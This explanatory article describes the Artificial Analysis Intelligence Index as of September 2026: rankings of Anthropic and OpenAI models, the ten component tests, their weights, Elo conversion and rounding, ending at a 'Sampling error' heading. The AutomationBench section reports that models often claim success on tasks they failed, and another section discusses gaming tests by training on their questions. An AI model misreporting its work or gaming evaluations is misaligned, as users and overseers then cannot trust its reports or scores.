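# Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, September 2026

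## The ranking of 28 September 2026

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a score for language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, runs each model through a set of tests (ten in September 2026) and takes a weighted average of the results. The ranking of models by this score changes with every major release.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, on 28 September 2026, and Artificial Analysis posted its score that afternoon. *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026), from the financial news site 24/7 Wall St., reproduced the post, which put the model in second place with 56 points. It scored two points below Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's more expensive model from the week before, and three above GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, ranked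 lower.

| Model | Developer | Score | Effort setting | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | max, with fallback | 22 September 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 56 | max | 28 September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 | max | early September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | 48 | max | 22 September 2026 |

Claude Opus 5.5's 58 comes from Artificial Analysis' page on the model, *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. "With fallback" means that another model answers when the model's safeguards stop a request. Astra's 53 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Sol's 48 comes from Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026), a blog review of the launch. The 48 is consistent with Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), which reports that Sol's successor scored one point below Astra and four above Sol.

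These are four models of interest, not the four highest-ranked. Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, had tied with Astra earlier in the month, and the older Claude Opus 5 also ranked above Sol.

### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis' home page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, also has sections on speech, image and video models, coding agents, and the companies that host models. It compares language models on price and speed as well as test results. By late September its charts drew on 673 language models, counting different settings of the same model separately.

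Artificial Analysis runs the index's tests itself, giving every model identical prompts, and that is most of the appeal. A developer's own launch figures come with the developer's choice of tests and opponents. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, Digital Matters found only one independent measurement on launch day, and it was this index. Every other number came from OpenAI, which had compared Sol with Claude Opus 5 and left out Opus 5.5. (OpenAI could hardly have done otherwise: by the blog's account, Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 about ninety minutes earlier.)

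The company's products are based on the same work. They include Optima, which customers use to build their own benchmarks, a tool that recommends models according to the user's priorities, and a data platform with separate terms of use. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, discloses that the company's founder, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, has a stake in Artificial Analysis. The article also calls the index an important measuring stick for language models. Many people outside Artificial Analysis treat it as one, but this endorsement comes from an investor's publication.

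Artificial Analysis also works with the developers it ranks. In *Claude Sonnet 5*, published on 30 June 2026, the company wrote that it had helped Anthropic evaluate the model before release. Such early access makes a launch-day score possible, and presumably gives the company some reason to stay on good terms with the labs. That article, at least, shows little sign of flattery, since its headline finding was that Sonnet 5 would cost more per task than a larger Anthropic model once a promotional price ended.

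### Tokens, effort and cost

A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, often a piece of a word. Developers set one price per million tokens for input, which is everything the customer sends, and a higher one for output, which is everything the model writes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) lists $2 for input and $10 for output, so a customer who sends 3,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back pays 1.6 cents. The same exchange costs 3.2 cents with Opus 5.5, at $4 and $20, and 8 cents with Astra, at $10 and $50. GPT-6 Sol has the same prices as Sonnet 5.5.

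Cached input, which is text the developer's servers have recently processed and stored, has a lower price. For Sonnet 5.5 it is $0.20 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal input price. The discount matters most when a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools such as a command line, because each step tends to resend the whole history of the job.

Current models reason in writing before they answer, and the customer pays for that reasoning as output, along with the answer. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons. Astra has five effort levels (low, medium, high, xhigh and max), and Artificial Analysis scores each one separately. In its tests, an average task cost $0.82 at low effort and $3.26 at max.

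All four scores in the table are for max effort. Running the same model at a lower setting costs less and usually gives weaker results, but not always. On a separate index for coding agents, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.1 Sol scored three points higher at xhigh than at max.

Cost per task depends on both the price of a model's tokens and how many it uses. For each test, Artificial Analysis adds up the cost of input, cached text, reasoning and answers, and divides the total by the number of tasks. It then averages these figures across the tests, using the same weights as the index.

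A model with a low price per token can still be expensive by this measure if it uses many tokens. Sonnet 5 had list prices of $3 and $15 per million tokens, against $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. Yet The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases*, drawing on Artificial Analysis' data, put the average cost per task at $2.29 with Sonnet 5 and about $1.97 with Opus 4.8. Sonnet cost more because it used far more tokens. The higher list price seems never to have taken effect, since Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported that Anthropic made an introductory rate of $2 and $10 permanent in August.

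Token price is a poor guide to total cost for the September leaders as well. Opus 5.5's tokens cost 60% less than Astra's, but its average task cost $5.98, compared with $3.26 for Astra. Sonnet 5.5, which scored 56 points, also has a low token price, but it used more output tokens per task than any model Artificial Analysis had measured before.

### The model families

Both developers use recurring names to show where a model sits on a scale from cheap to capable, and a number to show its generation. Anthropic's names, in that order, are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. Anthropic presents Haiku as the model for high-volume work on a tight budget, Sonnet as strongest at well-defined everyday jobs such as fixing bugs and making slides or spreadsheets, and Opus as the model for complex work that needs careful judgement.

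Fable costs more than Opus, but by late September it no longer had better results. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Opus 5.5 costs 60% less per token than Fable 5.1. Sonnet 5.5 was the second model of the 5.5 generation, and a Haiku model was due within weeks.

OpenAI's model tiers, from lowest to highest, are Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra. The GPT-5.6 generation, which Artificial Analysis (2026) reviewed in July, had only the first three. In September OpenAI added Astra and released no new Terra. Franzen described Luna as the model for narrow, repetitive jobs such as summarising and extracting information. Sol was for recurring complex work such as building features, reviewing code or analysing data, which left Astra for the largest projects and for hard science and mathematics. GPT-6 Luna's tokens cost a hundredth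 as much as Astra's, and Sol's cost a fifth as much.

By token price, the counterpart of Sonnet 5.5 was GPT-6 Sol, which scored eight points lower, and the counterpart of Fable 5.1 was Astra. The 28 September result was news because a middle-tier model from one company had outscored the other company's top-tier model.

### Three weeks of changes

The contest had been level at the start of the month. Artificial Analysis published its first results for Astra on 3 September, then changed the index on 4 and 7 September. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it had been holding back updates to keep the ranking stable during a run of major launches, but decided that models were improving too fast to wait for the next full edition. It dropped a science test that the best models had largely mastered and added harder tasks. It also gave more weight to tests with private questions or answers, which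 developers cannot train a model on.

Harder tests lowered scores considerably. Sonnet 5 scored 53 in June. Sonnet 5.5 scored 56 on the September tests, 18 points more than Sonnet 5, which puts the older model at 38 on those tests. Claude Fable 5 fell from 60 at the start of July to 50 on 7 September. Scores are comparable only within the same edition of the index, which on 28 September was version 4.3.2.

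On 7 September, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra joint first with scores of 53. Claude Opus 5 followed at 51, then Claude Fable 5 at 50, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 48 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 47. Fable 5.1 did better than Astra on long office projects and scientific programming, while Astra did better on command-line work and automating business processes. Fable 5.1 cost an average of $7.63 per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra.

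The tie for first place lasted until 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which scored 58, five points above the previous leaders. GPT-6 Sol came out within hours of Opus 5.5 and scored 48, one point above GPT-5.6 Sol, at half the price per token. Digital Matters judged the GPT-6 Sol launch to be mainly a price cut. On 28 September, Sonnet 5.5 took second place, giving Anthropic the top two positions.

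The table's row for GPT-6 Sol went out of date on 29 September, when OpenAI replaced that model with GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 52 and cost $0.72 per task, down from $1.05. After the tests changed again, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra within a point of Opus 5.5 on 27 October. By 17 November two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, held the top two places, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

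### What a small lead could mean

People interpret gaps of this size differently. 24/7 Wall St. thought the two-point gap between Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 was so narrow that most real tasks would feel the same with either model. An average of test scores doesn't directly establish that. If it is right, though, the three-point gap between Sonnet 5.5 and Astra cannot mean much more, and "second place" overstates a result that is close to a draw. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* took a similar view of the January ranking, in which the top three models scored 51, 49 and 48. It called the leaders neck and neck and complained that even the tougher tests failed to separate them.

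Large gaps between models are easier to believe in than small ones. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk by Artificial Analysis co-founder George Cameron, describes how he showed a year's progress by comparing office work by Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5.5. Models that far apart in age produce visibly different documents, but two models released in the same week may not.

The average also doesn't show where a lead comes from. If a test carries a tenth of the weight, a model that scores twenty percentage points higher on it gains two points in the total. So a two-point lead could come from being slightly better at everything, or from being much better at command-line work and no better at anything else, and a buyer would want to know which. The lead could also be partly chance, if the same model would score a point or two differently on a second run. How much a lead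 of two or three points shows therefore depends on what tasks the ten tests contain and how precisely their average measures performance on them.

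## The ten tests in the index

Version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index combined ten tests in four categories. Agents (office work and the use of business software) made up 30% of the score, general 30%, coding 20% and scientific reasoning 20%. Artificial Analysis set these weights for version 4.3 on 7 September. Two small updates later in the month introduced newer judge models and a new way of calculating some ratings, but did not change the weights. Most of the other details in the table come from Artificial Analysis' methodology page, which still describes tests that are no longer in the index.

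| Category | Test | Items | Attempts at each | Grading | Private | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks | 1 | Judge models: pass/fail checks and paired comparisons | Yes | 15% |
| Agents | GDPval-AA | 220 tasks | 1 | Judge models: paired comparisons | No | 10% |
| Agents | AutomationBench-AA | 657 tasks | 1 | Program: share of objectives met, zero if any guardrail is broken | Yes | 5% |
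| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 tasks | 3 | Program: every check must pass | No | 10% |
| Coding | SciCode | 288 subproblems | Not stated | Program: each subproblem counts separately | No | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 6,000 questions | Not stated | Judge model: accuracy (10%) and non-hallucination (5%) | Yes | 15% |
| General | GDP.pdf | 100 tasks | 5 | Judge model: every criterion must be met | No | 10% |
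| General | AA-LCR | 100 questions | Not stated | Judge model: match with the official answer | No | 5% |
| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam | 2,158 questions | Not stated | Judge model: match with the official answer | No | 10% |
| Scientific reasoning | CritPt | 70 problems | 5 | Program: match with the official solution | Solutions only | 10% |

"AA" at the start of a name marks a test that Artificial Analysis wrote, and "AA" at the end marks its version of someone else's test. The three tests it wrote make up 35% of the score.

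Six of the tests, which carry 65% of the weight, use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's work. Ordinary computer programs grade the other four. Where an attempt is either right or wrong, Artificial Analysis reports pass@1, the share of attempts that succeed. A model that passes a task in two out of three attempts gets two thirds of the credit for it.

In four of the tests, the three in the agents category and Terminal-Bench, the model works as an agent instead of answering once. Together, these four tests account for 40% of the index's weight.

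### Office projects: AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA

AA-Briefcase simulates projects inside a company. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four, in data science, product management, banking operations and strategy for heavy industry. Each runs for several weeks, with up to five tasks a week. Experts from companies including Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group spent months developing the tasks.

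For each task, the model gets a description of the job and access to the project's files, usually hundreds of them. The four projects have nearly 2,000 files in total, including email and chat archives with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Some files contradict each other. The model works on a Linux machine with no internet connection, where it can run commands and, if it accepts images, look at its own output. It has up to 500 turns to produce files such as a financial model, a board presentation or a design mock-up, and it can't ask questions.

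The tasks in a project build on one another, but each is a separate run. In later weeks the model may receive the same standard version of the earlier work as every other model. A bad start therefore doesn't spoil the rest of the project, which makes comparisons between models fairer but the test a little less like real work.

Judge models grade each submission with pass/fail checks on whether the tested model followed its instructions, found requirements buried in the files, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. They also compare the submission with another model's work on the same task, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. Artificial Analysis combines the checks and both comparisons into an Elo rating, a score calculated from paired comparisons. A larger gap between two ratings means the higher-rated model wins more often.

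The 91 scored tasks are private, but Artificial Analysis has released a fifth project as an example in *AA Briefcase Lite*. In this project, a firm called Halberd is examining a New Zealand egg producer, Aurora Eggs, before a possible investment. The first task is to draw the country's egg market on a single page, and the model must submit both the PDF and the source code that produces it.

One check on that page is that Aurora's market share must be 17–19%, because an industry expert gives 18% in an interview. An earlier chat message contains a draft figure of 15%, so a model fails if it copies the draft or averages the two numbers. The page must also attribute the 2027 deadline for ending sales of caged eggs to the supermarkets' own commitments, and a model that calls it a legal ban fails. Another check is whether the page follows two of Halberd's house rules by using American spelling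 and making no recommendation for or against the deal.

In the paired comparisons, the judge considers criteria such as how many sources each page uses and how tidy the drawing is. One of the seven points in the presentation comparison is the spacing of shapes and labels, and a page with overlapping shapes loses on it almost automatically.

The judge that marks the pass/fail checks receives the task, the criterion and the submitted work, but none of the project's source files. Its marks therefore depend on whether the people who wrote the criterion got the facts right.

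When Artificial Analysis launched the test in June, Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate, but it met every check on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model passed more than half of the checks. The stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the prompt and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. A model can still earn a high rating with results like these because the rating depends on how it does against other models.

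Presentation seems to benefit when a model looks at images of its own output, a habit that has little to do with analysis. Fable 5 did this about 21 times per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did it about once every ten tasks and often submitted files it had never looked at. The two models differ in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

GDPval-AA covers similar work in shorter, unconnected tasks. They come from GDPval, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI assembled across 44 occupations, with five public tasks for each. The model gets the task and any reference files, and has 250 turns to produce documents, spreadsheets or other files. In this test it can also search the web.

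*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) examines one of the public tasks, in which the model works in federal grant management and must design a tool for compliance reviews. The prompt names the relevant federal regulations, but the task includes no reference documents. The paper points out that the task ends when the model submits the tool. Any inspecting and record-keeping would happen later, when somebody used the tool in a review, so the score covers only the design.

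In OpenAI's original test, human experts compare a model's work with a human professional's. Artificial Analysis uses AI judges to compare the work of two models. The judges see the task, the reference files and both submissions, but not which model produced each one. A high score in the index therefore means that the judges tend to prefer a model's work to other models' work. The score alone doesn't show whether a professional would have done better.

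### Business software: AutomationBench-AA

AutomationBench-AA has only 5% of the weight, but its grading is stricter in one respect than that of any other agentic test in the index. Zapier, which sells software for connecting web applications, created the original test. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes simulated versions of 47 business applications, including email, calendars, spreadsheets and sales databases. The model sends requests to read or change the data in these applications. It first has to find the available requests with a keyword search that returns five results at a time.

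In one published example, a Zoom meeting and a Google Calendar event clash at 2 p.m. The model must look up the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet, mark the one with lower priority as rescheduled, and post a summary with both ID numbers to a Slack channel. According to the task's notes, the model should also check the inbox for emails that override the policy, though the prompt doesn't mention any emails.

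A program grades the result by inspecting the applications' data after the model finishes, and ignores the steps the model took. Artificial Analysis divides the checks into objectives and guardrails. An objective is something the model has to make true, such as the message being in the Slack channel. A guardrail is something already true at the start that the model must keep true. Zapier added guardrails so that a model couldn't, for example, succeed by emailing everyone in the company instead of just the intended recipient.

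The model's score for a task is the percentage of objectives it completes, or zero if it breaks any guardrail. For example, a model that completes four of five objectives scores 80%, but it scores zero if it also changes a record it should have left alone.

Zapier's own scoring gives no partial credit, because the company reasons that businesses have no use for a half-finished workflow. Under that rule, the best model in April, Claude Opus 4.7, passed only 9.9% of the tasks. Artificial Analysis does give partial credit. In the results it published on 7 September, the leading model scored 68.5% but fully completed only 41.6% of the tasks, so about 27 points of its score came from unfinished tasks.

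Failures might not be easy to spot, since models often report success when they have failed. Shepard and Salimans found that Opus 4.7 did this in 72% of its failures and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. Common mistakes included giving up a search too early and processing only some of the items on a list.

The authors fed patterns from Zapier customers' workflows into AI models, used the output to write artificial tasks, and made them harder by adding irrelevant records, misleadingly similar names and rules that override other rules. They acknowledge that tasks made this way may be unrealistic or even impossible, and that there are too many to review by hand. To check whether the tasks could be solved, they gave models hints about which requests to use, and even small models such as Claude Haiku then scored around 80–100%. So most of the tasks are possible, and much of the difficulty is in finding the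 right information and requests.

### Coding: Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SciCode

In Terminal-Bench 4.0 the model controls a computer by typing commands. Researchers at Stanford University developed the test with the Laude Institute and open-source contributors. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists the fields of the test's 66 tasks as software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media. An older edition, which was part of the index until June, included tasks named "cobol-modernization", "password-recovery" and "install-windows-xp".

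Each task has its own automatic checks, which run in a separate environment that the model can't reach. The model passes only if its work passes every check, so a program that does nine things correctly and a tenth incorrectly scores zero. On AutomationBench-AA, by contrast, meeting nine objectives out of ten would earn 90% if no guardrail was broken.

Artificial Analysis runs every model through the same harness, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. The harness for Terminal-Bench 4.0 is mini-swe-agent, which provides little more than a command line. The model can take up to 500 steps and always sees the full record of its previous steps. Using the same harness makes the comparison even, but developers often build more elaborate harnesses for their own products, and the same model might do better or worse in one of those.

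SciCode tests a narrower skill, writing code for scientific problems. Scientists from 16 fields wrote 80 problems like those that come up in laboratory work and split them into subproblems, 288 of which are in the test set. For each subproblem, the model gets a description, the relevant scientific background, the code for the earlier steps and the first line of the next function, and has to write the rest of that function in Python. Since the background is provided, the test depends more on turning a method into working code than on knowing the science.

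A program then runs the code. Each subproblem counts separately, so a model earns credit for the steps it gets right even if it never solves a whole problem. In early September, Artificial Analysis raised the time limit for running the code from 60 seconds to 300 because correct but slow code had been failing. The company's list of tests, *AI Model Evaluations*, now marks SciCode as under review, with no reason given.

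### Facts and documents: AA-Omniscience, GDP.pdf and AA-LCR

AA-Omniscience has 15% of the weight, the same as AA-Briefcase. The model answers short factual questions from memory. The September edition had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in areas such as business, law, health, software engineering and the humanities. A judge model labels each response correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

The test is meant to show whether a model declines to answer questions it would get wrong. Its standalone score adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and doesn't change when the model declines. The Intelligence Index uses two other figures from the same responses. Accuracy, the proportion of correct answers, has 10% of the index's weight, and the non-hallucination rate has 5%. The non-hallucination rate is one minus the hallucination rate, which rises when a model gives wrong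 answers where it could have declined.

Declining is therefore better than guessing wrong, because neither adds to accuracy but only the wrong guess raises the hallucination rate. A correct guess improves accuracy, which has twice the weight, so a model with a good chance of being right still gains by answering. Models can reach the same total in different ways. One with 60% accuracy and a 20% non-hallucination rate gets six points plus one from this test, while one with 50% and 40% gets five plus two. The second answers fewer questions correctly, but somebody looking up a drug dose or a point of law might well prefer it.

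GDP.pdf tests how well models find answers in long professional documents. It comes from Surge AI, a company that produces data for training and testing models. Working professionals in ten fields, including finance, healthcare, law and construction, supplied questions from their own jobs along with the original documents, such as insurance policies, floor plans, datasheets and scanned deeds (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, *GDP.pdf*, 2026). Artificial Analysis counts 4,592 pages and 1,275 grading criteria across the 100 tasks, or roughly 46 pages and 13 criteria per task.

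A typical question from human resources is how an employee's plan costs change after adding a dependent. The answer is in a benefits table divided into bands by length of service. One model picked the wrong band. Another found the right band but reported numbers that weren't in it. Garre and colleagues found that misreading tables was the most common error, and that models also made mistakes with footnotes, exclusions and later amendments. These mistakes are hard to notice because the clause or number the model cites usually exists somewhere in the document.

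Some questions have no answer in the document, perhaps because a figure is blacked out or nobody reported it. The model gets credit on these only if it says plainly that the document doesn't contain the answer.

An attempt at a GDP.pdf task passes only if it meets every criterion. This rule keeps scores low and magnifies small differences between models, so a modest improvement in reading could double a model's score. Suppose a task has 13 criteria and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would pass the task about 25% of the time (0.9¹³). At 95% per criterion, it would pass about 51% of the time. The criteria aren't actually independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

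The choice of questions also lowers scores. Garre and colleagues kept a question only if at least two leading models had made a serious mistake on it, such as a wrong final answer or an invented claim. In their own July results, the best of 17 models passed 30.7% of the tasks. A low score on these questions doesn't mean a model fails most questions about ordinary documents.

In the original test, Surge AI sends the model a PDF file, which each developer's software processes. Artificial Analysis instead extracts the text and sends it with images of the pages, so that differences in PDF software don't affect the comparison between models. It also uses a different judge model and warns against comparing its scores with Surge AI's.

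AA-LCR (long context reasoning) tests reasoning over several long documents at once. Each of its 100 questions comes with about 100,000 tokens of text, roughly the length of a novel. The material includes company reports, legal documents, government consultations and survey reports, and the model must combine information from several documents to answer. A judge model then decides whether the answer is consistent with the official one. AA-LCR is text only, unlike GDP.pdf, which partly tests reading tables and drawings.

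When Artificial Analysis updated AA-LCR in early September, it corrected 16 of the answer keys for the test's 100 questions. AA-LCR has a weight of only 5%, so the effect on the index would have been small, but the corrections show that models are sometimes marked wrong because of errors in the answer key.

### Academic questions: Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of 2,500 difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and the data company Scale AI. Artificial Analysis uses the 2,158 questions that need no image, which cover mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. Some are multiple choice and the others have a short, exact answer. The model has no tools and gives an explanation, an answer and a confidence level from 0 to 100%. A judge model scores only the final answer, comparing it with the official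 one and allowing a small margin of error for numbers.

The creators chose the exam's questions partly by testing them on models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The exam may therefore be biased against those models, and Artificial Analysis discourages comparing them directly with others. This doesn't affect the four models of September 2026, which are much newer, but their developers have had plenty of time to come across the questions.

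CritPt is the more specialised of the two science tests. It has 70 research-level physics problems, which its authors wrote for the test instead of taking them from published work. The model has to produce a number, a formula or a Python function. It works through the problem and, in a second step, puts its answer into a fixed format that a program can check. If the answer is a function, the program runs test cases on it.

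The CritPt team runs the grading server and lets only approved labs and researchers use it, which keeps the solutions private. The grading doesn't rely on a language model to judge whether an answer is close enough, so it is less open to dispute than the grading of Humanity's Last Exam. The team later revised the problems to correct errors and typos and add missing details, so a few of the problems in use in September may have been faulty.

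### Why some of the tests are private

Four tests with private questions or answers, AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt, made up 45% of the September index. Artificial Analysis says the privacy is meant to prevent gaming. A model trained on a test's questions and answers may do well by remembering them, and its score will then overstate how well it handles new problems. This can also happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of web text, and public tests are easy to find on the web.

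The private share was 20% until the beginning of September. Version 4.2 raised it to 40%, mainly by adding AA-Briefcase, and version 4.3 raised it to 45% by adding AutomationBench-AA.

The tests described as private differ in how much is unpublished. For AA-Briefcase, the instructions, project files and grading criteria are all unpublished. AutomationBench-AA uses 657 unpublished tasks, but Zapier has released 600 similar tasks that developers can practise on. Shepard and Salimans used additional techniques to make the private tasks harder, partly so that mastering the public ones wouldn't be enough. Artificial Analysis has published 600 of the 6,000 questions in AA-Omniscience. For CritPt, only the solutions are secret.

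Keeping a test private protects it only partly. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, Artificial Analysis has to send the tasks there and rely on the developer not to collect them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the test for mistakes. Anyone could have found the errors in AA-LCR's answer keys, but only Artificial Analysis and its contributors could find any similar ones in AA-Briefcase.

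The other 55% of the score comes from public tests. GDP.pdf is the most exposed, because Garre and colleagues have released all 100 tasks with their documents and grading criteria. A lead that comes mostly from the private tests therefore deserves somewhat more trust, although this isn't evidence that any developer trained on the public ones.

### What the score leaves out

The index is almost entirely in English. Artificial Analysis tests other languages separately in its Multilingual Index, which covers 16 languages, including Chinese, Hindi, Yoruba and Burmese. The score also excludes speech. Images play a small part, mainly as page images in GDP.pdf and in the files that models inspect in the office tests. Artificial Analysis has a separate test for visual reasoning.

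Speed and price don't affect the score either. A model that takes twenty minutes and costs several dollars to complete a task gets the same credit as one that completes it in a minute for a few cents.

The index also didn't measure safety. The closest measures in September were the guardrails in AutomationBench-AA and the non-hallucination rate, and neither concerns harmful requests. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Safety Index, which measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A model's safeguards can affect its Intelligence Index score in one way, by blocking a test question it might have answered correctly, but the company describes that effect as immaterial.

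The index also no longer tests conversation with a user. Until 7 September it included 𝜏³-Banking, in which a model handled customer support for a bank and another model played the customer. AutomationBench-AA replaced it. In all ten current tests, the model receives one set of instructions and works alone until it finishes, so the score doesn't measure whether it asks a sensible question when the instructions are unclear, or how it responds when the user changes their mind halfway through.

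## How the tests become one number, and how exact it is

Artificial Analysis turns the ten tests into one number by multiplying each score by the test's weight and adding up the results:

Index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₁s₁₁

Here *s* is a model's score on a test, from 0 to 100, and *w* is the test's weight as a fraction. The sum has eleven terms because AA-Omniscience supplies two, one for accuracy and one for the non-hallucination rate.

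For example, Artificial Analysis reported Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores of 59.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 52.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 in early September. The test counts for a tenth of the index, so it contributed 5.9 points to Astra's total of 53 and 5.2 points to Fable 5.1's total.

The total adds pass rates, partial credit, a rate of avoided errors and two converted Elo ratings, so a total of 58 doesn't mean that a model got 58% of anything right. The Elo conversion also affects how much those two tests count toward the total.

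### Converting Elo ratings

Elo ratings have no natural minimum or maximum, so they can't go straight into an average with percentages. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives this rule for AA-Briefcase:

score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

Elo ratings of 500 or less count as 0, and ratings of 2,500 or more count as 1. A rating of 1,500 gives a score of 0.5, which adds 7.5 of the test's possible 15 points to the index. Between those limits, an extra 100 Elo points raise the score by 0.05 and the index by 0.75 points.

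GDPval-AA follows the same rule, according to the wiki article *GDPval-AA v2* on systems-analysis.ru. A chart label on Artificial Analysis' home page showed the same formula in August, and the company has not listed a new one among its later changes. Since GDPval-AA has less weight, 100 Elo points on it are worth 0.5 index points.

An Elo lead of 100 points is larger than it looks from these figures. On the usual Elo scale, it means winning about 64% of comparisons. The conversion is slightly more complicated in version 4.3.2, which calculates ratings with Crowd-BT, a method that also accounts for the quality of the judges. If judges sometimes prefer the weaker submission by mistake, the real difference between the models is larger than you would infer from the win rate alone. Artificial Analysis says the switch to Crowd-BT shifted the ratings but mostly kept the models in the same order.

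Elo ratings are meaningful only relative to one another, so Artificial Analysis has to fix one rating on each test and measure the others from it. In version 4.3.2, it set GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1,000 on AA-Briefcase and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at max effort to 1,600 on GDPval-AA. In June, it had instead set the work of human experts to 1,000 on GDPval-AA. Under the conversion rule, an expert would have scored 25 out of 100, so the converted score is very different from an exam mark.

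The rule also reduces the influence of the Elo tests on the ranking. At the beginning of September, Artificial Analysis described Astra's lead of about 85 Elo points over GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase as substantial, but it added only 0.6 points to the gap between them on the index. Astra's lead of 19.2 percentage points over the same model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 added 1.9. AA-Briefcase added less despite its larger weight because 85 points is a small part of a 2,000-point range. With a 1,000-point range, the same lead would have added twice as much. Artificial Analysis says it may adjust the range as models improve.

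### Frozen ratings

A model's Elo rating keeps changing after its release as new opponents arrive and judges make more comparisons. To keep the index stable, Artificial Analysis freezes the index's copy of that rating when it adds the model. VentureBeat, a technology news site, described the same practice in January's version 4.0 of the index.

The live rating can differ noticeably from the frozen one. Claude Fable 5 started at 1,818 on GDPval-AA in June and was at about 1,756 in a July snapshot, according to systems-analysis.ru. GDPval-AA then made up 20% of the index, so using the live rating would have lowered the model's index score by 0.6 points within weeks, with no change in the model.

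Freezing prevents such drift, but it also preserves any luck in the first rating. Artificial Analysis has refreshed the frozen GDPval-AA ratings at least once, after a technical revision during version 4.0. Freezing also makes the index hard to reproduce from published figures. Raschka (2026), whose online gallery compares the designs of language models, calculates category scores from the results on Artificial Analysis' pages and warns that their average can differ from the official total. The frozen AA-Briefcase ratings and rounding cause the difference.

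### What a two-point gap amounts to

Opus 5.5 led Sonnet 5.5 by two points. If the whole gap came from one test and the models were equal on the other nine, this is how far apart they would have to be on that test:

| Test or component | Difference worth two index points | In tasks or questions |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 267 Elo points | – |
| GDPval-AA | 400 Elo points | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | 40 percentage points | – |
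| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 20 percentage points | 13 of 66 tasks |
| SciCode | 20 percentage points | 58 of 288 subproblems |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 20 percentage points | 1,200 of 6,000 questions |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 40 percentage points | – |
| GDP.pdf | 20 percentage points | 20 of 100 tasks |
| AA-LCR | 40 percentage points | 40 of 100 questions |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 20 percentage points | 432 of 2,158 questions |
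| CritPt | 20 percentage points | 14 of 70 problems |

Most of these differences would be very large for two models released in the same week. A two-point gap is more likely to be the sum of smaller leads, partly offset by tests on which the lower-ranked model did better. Spread evenly, it would be 40 Elo points on each of the two tests that use ratings and two percentage points on each of the others. Two percentage points on Terminal-Bench is little more than one extra task.

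Some test items count for much more than others. Passing one more Terminal-Bench task on all three attempts adds 0.15 points to the index. One more correct answer on AA-Omniscience adds less than 0.002 points to the accuracy component, so one Terminal-Bench task counts for about as much as 90 factual questions. This makes sense if a task of several hundred steps reveals more about a model than a factual question does, but it also means a few tasks can move the total.

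### Rounding

Artificial Analysis usually publishes the index as a whole number. A score of 58 can be anything from 57.5 to just under 58.5, and 56 anything from 55.5 to just under 56.5. Before rounding, then, the gap between Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 was between one and three points. Sonnet's lead over Astra, three points in the published scores, was between two and four.

Rounding can also make different scores look tied. Astra and Fable 5.1 both had 53 points on 7 September, but their unrounded scores could have been almost a full point apart. That gap would be larger than the amount Astra's advantage on Terminal-Bench added to its index score.

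In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave a score to one decimal place, 27.6 for North Mini Code, a small model from Cohere. Reporting decimals would remove the rounding problem, but it might also encourage readers to treat differences of tenths of a point as meaningful, and the tests aren't precise enough for that.

### Sampling error
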